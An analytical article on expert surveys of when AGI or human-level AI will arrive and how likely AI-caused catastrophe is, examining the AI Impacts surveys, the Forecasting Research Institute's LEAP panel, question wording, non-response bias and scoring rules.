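Unlike these surveys, the Cybernews poll of October 2026 let its 103 researchers answer that AGI already exists, and 22.3% did. According to Playtech, another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The first three groups make up 66%, so the median respondent expects AGI between 2029 and 2031, compared with 2042 for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts survey.

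This difference can't be attributed to a single cause. The Cybernews definition requires only a wide range of intellectual tasks, so AGI needn't do every task, be cheaper than people, or do physical work such as wiring a house. The poll also took place almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, and AI advanced a great deal in between.

The sample was also different. Cybernews polled people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including unreviewed preprints, and 43.7% of them were in Europe. With only 103 respondents, the 22.3% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the respondents are typical of the field.

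The list of answers may also have had an effect. An AI Impacts respondent who thinks HLMI has arrived can enter 0 years or 100%, but the question doesn't list that view as an option. A pollster who offers "already exists" as an answer signals that it is a respectable opinion. Some people also seem to have read the definitions very loosely, because 5.9% said that superintelligence already exists, even though the poll defined it as a system considerably better than the best human experts across many fields.

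Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, takes the "already exists" answers as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means. The answers to another question also suggest that respondents had different definitions in mind. More than half (52.4%) said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said that AGI exists or will within five years, at least 18% gave both answers. They could consistently expect a breakthrough within that time, but any who thought that AGI already exists and still needs one were using two definitions.

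To measure the effect of the option itself, Cybernews would have had to leave it off the list for a random half of the sample.

### Percentages or odds

Some changes of wording make very little difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias. The two halves gave practically the same answers.

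The three versions of the question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power also produced similar answers. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% for the general version, 41% for the version limited to the next 100 years, and 51% for the version in which humans lose control of AI. The last figure should not be higher than the first, because the general version includes every case in which humans lose control, but a difference of 4 points could be chance.

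Changing the scale on which people answered had a much larger effect. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Some of them first saw the chances of a few rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that these estimates were lower by a factor of nearly one million.

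At least two things could explain this. In a box for percentages, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, whereas "1 in a million" is as easy to write as "1 in a hundred". The lightning example may also lead people to ask whether AI is really more likely to kill everyone than lightning is to kill one person. The experiment changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

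If AI researchers are equally sensitive, their median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something similar means very little. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that this is unlikely. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also entered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant a minuscule number. She adds that she knows of only one time the effect has been found, and that the answers people give after reading about lightning aren't necessarily more reliable.

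Grace's point about whole numbers is a good argument against the idea that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and report it badly. It is weaker if most people have no particular number in mind until someone asks. They would then construct one from cues in the question, and would sincerely mean 5% in one format and 1 in 20 million in the other. The HLMI and FAOL answers suggest that AI researchers can do this too.

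Her last argument is that if considering other rare events lowered estimates so drastically, people who had thought a lot about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such comparisons already. Their median in 2023 was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, people may think about a risk because it worries them, so their higher estimates may have prompted the thinking. A direct test would be to give "1 in X" and the lightning example to a random part of the next AI Impacts sample.

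The scale probably matters less for dates than for extinction, because an even chance is "1 in 2" on any scale. It could still affect the early years of a curve, where many probabilities are small. The median respondent in the fixed-years format gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years, and might have written 1 in 10,000 after reading about lightning. But if everyone who answered 2% or less had written practically zero, the average for that year would have fallen by at most about one percentage point, from 12% to 11%.

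## Who answers, and does that bias the results?

AI Impacts tries to reach everyone who has recently published at its chosen venues, but most do not respond. The response rate has fallen with each edition of the survey.

| Edition | Contacted | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

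The 2016 figures come from the original paper by Grace and colleagues, the 2022 and 2023 figures from their 2025 paper, and the 2024 figures from Portfolio. The number contacted in 2022 is an estimate calculated from the response rate. The drop in the response rate from 2023 to 2024 is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the 2023 count leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work, while the 2024 count seems to include every address emailed. Including those 1,607 addresses would make the 2023 rate 14%.

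Response rates like these are ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect around 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), who recruited AI researchers in similar ways, got 4%, according to Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts. Their sample of about 4,250 people was 53% larger than the 2023 one, so they must have contacted roughly 100,000. Grace adds that they don't appear to report any attempt to measure whether the other 96% held different views, though she is comparing a rival survey with her own.

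### What a low response rate can do

Suppose half of a field of 10,000 researchers expect HLMI before 2050. If 15% of each half answer a survey, the pollster gets 750 answers from each and correctly reports an even split. If 20% of those who expect HLMI before 2050 answer, but only 10% of the others do, the pollster gets 1,000 answers from the first half and 500 from the second, and reports that two-thirds of the field expects HLMI before 2050. The overall response rate is 15% in both cases, so the pollster can't use it to tell whether the result is biased.

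A high response rate would have limited the bias. If 9,000 of the 10,000 had answered, the reported share could have been at most 56%, even if everyone who didn't answer expected AGI late.

The size of the error is

(1 − r) × (R − N)

where r is the response rate, R is the share of respondents who hold the view and N is the share of non-respondents who hold it. In the second case, that is 0.85 × (67% − 47%), or 17 percentage points. If the response rate falls from 15% to 10%, the first factor rises only from 0.85 to 0.90. The lower rate in 2024 therefore can't explain much of that year's five-year shift in the HLMI date, unless the kind of person who answers changed too.

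Dates are also fairly resistant to this sort of bias. Suppose everyone in the field has a curve of the simple type used earlier for Ana, Ben and Chloe, with half the curves crossing 50% after 15 years and half after 50 years. The average curve crosses 50% after 26 years. If the people with early dates are twice as likely to answer, it crosses after 21. Even this severe distortion of the sample moves the date by only five years, less than a third of the 17-year gap between the two question formats.

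### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds at length to a different suspicion, that people worried about AI risk are keener to take part, which would inflate the survey's estimates of the chance of human extinction. The two biases would shift risk estimates in opposite directions but would probably shift predicted dates in the same direction, since enthusiasts and worriers both tend to take the prospect of HLMI seriously.

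The vague invitation makes it harder for either group to select itself, but recipients could still recognise the organisers. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The logo combinations got similar response rates. The affiliations made more difference, but this looks like noise, since Oxford did especially well alone and especially badly together with the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace was changing other parts of the email at the same time and says this wasn't a careful experiment. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, when the median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%, which is a better argument against this kind of bias.

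Some people could have left once they saw the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. Those 492 could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. An extreme assumption is that they all left because they found the subject absurd, and would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. Even then, including them would only reduce the share of people giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median would be just below 5%.

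Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Grace argues that if the topic had put many people off taking the survey, more would also have quit when they reached it. She also considers a worst case, in which the 5% who quit were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The median answer to that question would still be 5%.

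That argument is much weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished the survey. Of the 738 respondents that year, 559 answered the question about HLMI's long-run effects, and the other 179 had probably quit by then. Among those who answered, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% in 2023, when almost everyone answered. Counting all 179 as giving less than a 10% chance would lower the 2022 figure to 36%, so people quitting could in principle explain the whole difference, although a change of opinion could too.

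The completion rate also doesn't cover people who never opened the survey. In 2023 they accounted for about 15,200 of the working addresses, or 82%.

### The people who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About 620 chose "very little" or "a little", which the survey illustrated with examples such as the topic having come up in conversation a few times. Someone like that is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire out of concern about AI risk. Yet this group's median for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so worried volunteers can't be the reason the overall median is 5%.

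One table in the 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues seems to show a much bigger divide, but it probably contains a mistake, so it isn't good evidence that the sample is biased. In that table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Those percentages amount to about 1,000 people, but only about 1,030 in the entire survey gave 10% or more. That would leave fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 other respondents, most of whom had presumably thought a moderate amount. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%.

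Even among people who have hardly thought about AI risk, those who find the idea plausible may be more willing to answer than those who don't, and no analysis of the answers can rule this out. The test also applies only to the 2023 survey. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey the median answer to the general question about extinction rose to 10% and the response rate was lower, so AI Impacts would need to repeat the comparison.

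In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could say why, and twelve used it. Two said they declined partly to prevent the consequences of such research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention shifting from systemic problems to long-term risks. Critics worry about non-respondents like these two, but twelve answers are too few to show how common they are. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50. If the extra money brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, their answers would give some idea of what the remaining non-respondents think.

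### What the tests imply for dates

Nearly all of this evidence concerns risk. A sample's median estimate of extinction risk could match the field's even if the sample included too many people who expect HLMI soon.

The published figures give a rough limit on how far respondents with a special interest in timelines could have biased the results. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI will arrive. Suppose that none of them belonged in the sample and that all were certain HLMI would arrive by 2047. Without them, the average probability for 2047 would be 46% instead of 50%. The curve rises by around one point a year there, so the 50% date would move to about 2051, which means this group can't have brought the date forward by decades.

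This doesn't cover a milder bias across the whole sample, for example if researchers whose projects are going well answer more emails. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could at least calculate a separate HLMI date for people who had thought little about the subject.

### Women, senior researchers and industry

To compare respondents with non-respondents in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the overall response rate, women at about 66%, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84%.

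Grace and colleagues found that women were also underrepresented in 2016, making up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of a random group of non-respondents. In 2023 female respondents expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, whether good or bad, so their underrepresentation probably makes opinion look a little more polarised than it is. It can't shift the forecast dates much, because women were only around one in ten of the people contacted, and matching that proportion would raise their share of respondents by at most about five percentage points. Even if women's HLMI date were 20 years away from men's, this would move the overall date by about a year. The 2016 survey found no significant difference between men's and women's dates.

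Senior people are busier and less likely to respond. The 2016 respondents had 40% fewer citations on average than the non-respondents and had started their PhDs two and a half years later. Grace and colleagues described these differences as small, which seems to understate them. They also found, in both 2016 and 2023, that neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's HLMI date. But the 2023 check split just over 200 people into four groups, the smallest with 36, so it could easily have missed a ten-year difference between groups.

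Experience may slightly affect views on risk. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. If the survey had reached more veterans, the median risk estimate might have been a little lower.

### Asia and North America

The largest known difference between groups is geographical. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia predicted a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America predicted a 50% chance within 74 years. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. After Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question format, respondents with North American degrees still predicted a wait nearly three times as long as those with Asian degrees.

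These figures group respondents by where they studied, and many of those educated in Asia had since moved elsewhere. The gap between the two groups also varied by milestone. Both expected truck driving to be fully automated in 10 to 11 years, but for surgeons the Asian-educated group said 31 years and the North American group 41. The gap was largest for the broadest and most distant milestones, where respondents have the least evidence to draw on, and there is no settled explanation for it.

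Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also found this pattern. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, Asian-educated respondents put HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. "Everyone else" includes Europeans, whose forecasts were in between in 2016, so the smaller gap in 2023 doesn't prove that the difference has narrowed. Given the overall wait of 24 years, an 11-year gap implies waits of roughly 17 years for the Asian-educated group and 28 for the rest.

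Asian-educated researchers answer less often and forecast HLMI sooner, so the published HLMI date is slightly too late. They made up 39% of the people who forecast HLMI in 2023 and gave a region. If they had responded at the same rate as everyone else, they would have made up about 46%, and the date would have been less than a year earlier. They also gave a higher median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power, at 10% compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. Correcting for region would therefore make the HLMI date earlier and the estimated risk higher, which is the opposite of what Grace's critics suspect.

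The share of respondents educated in Asia also rose, from about 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2023 among those whose region is known. The HLMI date moved 14 years earlier between those surveys, and this increase would account for less than three of those years, even assuming the full 44-year regional gap found in 2016.

### Experts who don't publish

All of these comparisons are between people who were invited, and the surveys define an expert as someone who has published at the chosen venues.

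The 2016 survey polled machine learning researchers, 82% of whom worked in academia. Grace and colleagues asked whether other AI researchers would have answered differently, and were reassured by Walsh's survey, whose medians of 2061 and 2065 were close to their 2057. They called his question almost identical to theirs, but he had used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet, so the similar dates may mean that his respondents expected slower progress.

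The more serious gap today is at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI. Portfolio reports that they publish less at these venues, so the 2024 survey probably under-represents their staff. The low response rate from industry makes this worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the Forecasting Research Institute avoids relying on publications by recruiting technical staff at frontier companies for its panel.

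The missing researchers may know things that respondents don't. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, professors who answer surveys may be judging progress by weaker systems than company employees use.

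Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at a frontier company, four had done so before and nine were in academia. Most expected AI to move from assisting programmers to doing research by itself, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one at increasing speed. Someone who expects such an explosion has a reason to expect HLMI soon after AI can do research, so a survey with few people from frontier companies may give dates that are too late.

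But 25 interviews can't measure how large the divide is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so their response rate was 14%, about the same as that of the 2023 survey. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People with no interest in these subjects were unlikely to be invited. The groups are also small. If 8 of the 11 current and former frontier researchers held some view and only 3 of the 9 academics did, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in six. Interviews of 40 to 60 minutes can record people's reasons, which a questionnaire that collects only three numbers can't. These interviews also show that informed people inside and outside the companies disagree, and suggest in which direction.

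If each respondent counts equally, many frontier staff would have to be missing to change the survey's date by much. Suppose they make up 2% of the sample but should make up 10%, and that their average probability of HLMI by 2042 is 90%, compared with the published average of 50%. Giving them their full share would raise the average by about three percentage points and bring the 50% date forward by about three years. A bigger change would require giving their forecasts more weight than other people's, on the grounds that they have seen more. But they have chosen to work at companies that are trying to build AGI, and may have been more confident than their colleagues in academia before they saw anything.

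## How does the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel work?

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to do so about once a month for at least three years. The institute doesn't rely on publications alone to find experts, so the panel can include people at frontier AI companies who rarely publish. At least one of the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves, was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, named for their accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

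### Recruiting the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute looks for prominent people whom a policymaker would be likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts treats every author at its chosen venues alike. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first paper on the project, describes a separate search for each group. The institute found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and industry staff among contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies. It found economists through citations, conferences on AI and an existing panel of American economists, and policy specialists at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND.

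| Group | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

The table's total is 280 rather than 339, probably because it leaves out people who joined on a colleague's recommendation or whom the institute invited from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI.

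Industry staff were the hardest to recruit, as they were for AI Impacts. Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and takes a strong interest in AI risk.

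The institute weights the answers to correct for imbalances in the panel's makeup. Adjusting for effective altruism alone would make each panelist with ties to the movement count about half as much, and adjusting for lab employment alone would make each lab employee count more than twice as much. The institute adjusts for both together, along with age, experience, gender, education and continent, and gives the four kinds of expert equal weight. The weighting hardly changed the main results.

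That makes it unlikely that effective altruists account for the results, but weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. For example, a lab employee who agrees to a monthly survey may think differently from colleagues who ignored the invitation, and weighting would then make her unusual views count for more.

### Keeping them on the panel

An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each one, almost three times as long as AI Impacts' 2023 survey took, and earns slightly more per hour than AI Impacts paid. Superforecasters earn half as much per survey and take about twice as long, while members of the public get $8.

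The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The eighth wave, in spring 2026, still included 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed the first, out of at most 399.

Because those 264 people answered both waves, the institute can track how individuals changed their estimates, which AI Impacts can't do with its fresh samples. In both waves, they estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

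Each wave has five or six questions, usually on one theme. For example, the second wave covered scientific discovery, and the ninth covered catastrophes and cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave.

Panelists also write a rationale, a short explanation of each forecast. Experts wrote 92 words on average in the first three waves. The institute gives prizes for the best rationales and keeps the judging criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

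The rationales are useful because people can give similar numbers for very different reasons. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the fourth wave, some forecasters saw high valuations and the rush to build data centres as signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to increase companies' revenues dramatically without more workers. If there is a bubble and it bursts, the two groups should revise their forecasts very differently, which nobody could predict from the numbers alone.

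### Questions with fine print

The institute tries to write questions that it can later settle without argument. Each question comes with rules for deciding what happened, called resolution criteria, and often with a recent figure as a starting point. Panelists can then win prizes for accuracy as well as for their rationales.

To award those prizes, the institute uses proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. For a yes-or-no question, a common version is the squared error

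(q − x)²

where q is the probability the forecaster reports and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a panelist thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she reports 50% to seem open-minded, it is 0.25, and if she reports 0% to seem bold, it is 0.30. This gives her a reason to be honest about events in the next few years, but hardly any about AGI in 2050, since she would have to wait decades for the prize.

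Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, explains his forecasting method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For one question, he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and Mayland judged that it would roughly double each year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 (three doublings) and 17.3% for 2030 (six). The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland thinks he gave more weight than the experts did to the need to win over regulators city by city.

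For another question, he had to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The rules of the institute that awards the prizes turned out to matter a great deal. It recognises a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. For the 2027 deadline, someone would therefore have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave this a 2% chance, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. (The expert medians for the last two dates were 20% and 60%.)

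Precise criteria can make forecasts harder to interpret. Mayland's 2% is mainly a forecast about the prize rules, but someone who saw it in a chart would take it for a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability. Panelists who hadn't read the rules may also have been forecasting something different from those who had.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

For questions about quantities, panelists usually give three numbers. They think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 75% chance of falling below the highest. The institute can therefore measure disagreement between experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty.

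It fits a curve to each person's numbers, combines the curves and measures the variance of the result, a standard measure of spread. The total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

Suppose Ana expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and Ben expects 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of each forecast is 5 squared, or 25, so the average is also 25. Their central forecasts are each 5 points from the midpoint of 15%, so the variance between them is 25 as well. The total variance is 50, and half of it comes from their disagreement.

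Across all of LEAP's questions of this type in the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. These percentages depend partly on the fitted curves, but the raw answers show a similar balance. For example, when experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist with in 2030, the middle half of their central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median expert's own range, from lowest number to highest, was 9% to 28%.

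If all the experts agreed on the central forecast, about half of the variance would therefore remain, and the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%.

The experts' disagreement also isn't between professions. The institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Among those who joined, economists don't seem more sceptical than other experts, nor industry staff more enthusiastic. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did, and the public generally expected less than either.

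### Asking whether Nick Bostrom would call it AGI

The institute had to decide who would judge whether AGI had arrived, since no measurement could settle it. It had faced this problem in LEAP's predecessor, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields forecast catastrophes and related developments. They worked in four stages, partly in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

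One XPT question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the 2012–2013 poll, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives the medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

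These are small groups, and their forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The question still illustrates how relying on one person's judgement can affect a forecast. In a follow-up survey, participants gave the probability of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13% and the median expert 25%. Both figures are lower than the forecasts that Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2050, although the deadline is twenty years later.

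Many more people answered the follow-up, so the difference may partly come from who took part. Forecasters may also have expected Bostrom to accept something less than full replacement of human labor. A forecaster's 20% chance that he will say yes reflects both how she expects AI to develop and how she expects him to judge it.

### AGI by majority vote

LEAP replaced Bostrom with a vote of the panel. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists considered a commercially available AI system that could outperform professionals who are better at their job than 90% of their colleagues. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards. Running it could cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

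Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, they then estimated when. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability and, on that assumption, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. For the median superforecaster, the figures were 80% and 2047.

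It would be easy to summarise this as "experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that the vote never happens this century. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough idea of the overall forecast:

| Year | Chance by then, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

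On these figures, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050. If it rises evenly after that, it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058.

This calculation is only an illustration, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't always give the group's median for the combined chance. Suppose Ana gives a 90% chance that the vote happens and, assuming it does, an 80% chance that it happens by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 20%, and Chloe gives 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two figures gives 72%, 16% and 15%, and the median of those is 16%.

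The shortcut works if the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest, because the same person is then the median on both likelihood and timing. Real experts plausibly fit this pattern, at least roughly. Even if they don't, the median of their overall 50% dates can't be earlier than 2050, because allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't come can only make each person's date later.

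A vote also has some of the problems of relying on Bostrom. Panelists might raise their standards as AI improves, which forecasters have to allow for. The institute has committed to only three years of surveys, so someone would have to keep the panel going, or assemble a new one, to hold the vote in 2050. The voters are also forecasters, so they have a slight incentive to vote for whatever they predicted, although one vote among hundreds would rarely change the result.

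### Comparing 2050 with the AI Impacts dates

The 2024 AI Impacts survey put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042. That date allows for the possibility that HLMI never comes, so it is more comparable to LEAP's overall date in the late 2050s than to its 2050 date, which assumes that AGI will come before 2100. But AI Impacts also told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which should make the HLMI date earlier. The LEAP question, as the institute describes it, doesn't include that assumption.

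The milestones differ too. In most respects, LEAP's is easier to reach. It leaves out physical work, excuses the system from up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation and lets it cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers. But LEAP also requires a product that people can buy and a panel that agrees about it. (A footnote in the institute's announcement adds to the confusion by defining AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.)

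Once HLMI existed, LEAP's AGI would require little more than a commercial release and a vote. Someone with consistent views would probably expect LEAP's milestone before HLMI, or at most a few years after it. The forecasts actually put LEAP's milestone roughly 15 years after HLMI, so something other than the difference between the milestones must explain the gap.

The different dates may come from the wording of the questions. LEAP's definition mentions "every primarily non-physical occupation", and AI Impacts respondents give far later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2098, so LEAP's date falls between their two answers. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the surveys differ in other ways. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, and they answered 16 months later. The institute also takes the median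 of people's dates, while AI Impacts averages curves from two question formats. Until both groups answer the same question, the two dates can't show which group is more optimistic.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The results of one question in LEAP's first wave caused a dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

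The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published on 10 November 2025, wrongly presented the 23%, which is a share of votes, as the probability of the rapid scenario. It used this as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Suppose Ana sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 10% of them to choose "rapid" anyway, because people read such descriptions differently. The average share she should expect is

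0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he thinks that 26% of his colleagues are easily impressed and will choose "rapid". He also answers 26%, although he sees no chance of rapid progress.

Even Ana's answer depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses squared error, so her best answer is the average, 26%. If the penalty were the distance between her answer and the result, her best answer would be 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be 10%. Very few people would work this out while taking a survey.

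Two readers pointed out the problem online within weeks, and by early December the institute had corrected both the paper and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but at least one superforecaster on the panel said that he had misread the question and given the probability that "rapid" would be the most popular choice. Others probably made similar mistakes, since even the institute's researchers had described the result as a probability. So the 23% mixes answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

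The researchers asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. But the institute could have asked for a probability as well. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority. In the example, Ana would answer 20% to a question like that and Ben would answer 0%.

One reader also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected less progress still had to choose it. A LEAP researcher replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If informed people disagree that much about what AI can do today, votes in 2030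 may depend partly on how each voter reads the descriptions.

### A second group of experts

A separate survey offers a partial check on LEAP. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121 who met all their criteria. They paid participants $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average. Several of the researchers also work on LEAP and recruited people in similar ways, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

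These respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's. The table shows the averages.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| LEAP experts, first wave (predicted votes) | 28% | 49% | 23% |

LEAP's experts appear to expect faster progress. The confusion about votes may explain part of this, because someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely should still expect a few panelists to choose it, as Ana does. But the confusion doesn't easily explain why LEAP's figure for slow progress is ten points lower.

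The median expert in LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance in the first wave and again in February and March 2026. A survey run between those two waves found a median of 10%, so timing doesn't explain the difference either. Economists' medians were also 20% in LEAP and 10% in the other survey, so the mix of professions isn't the reason. The people who agreed to a monthly panel may be more optimistic about AI than those who agreed to a single eight-hour survey.

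The two groups agree much more closely on the economy. The median expert's forecast for annual US economic growth to 2030 was 2.7% in LEAP and 2.5% in the other survey. In the rapid scenario, the forecasts were 4.0% and 3.5%.

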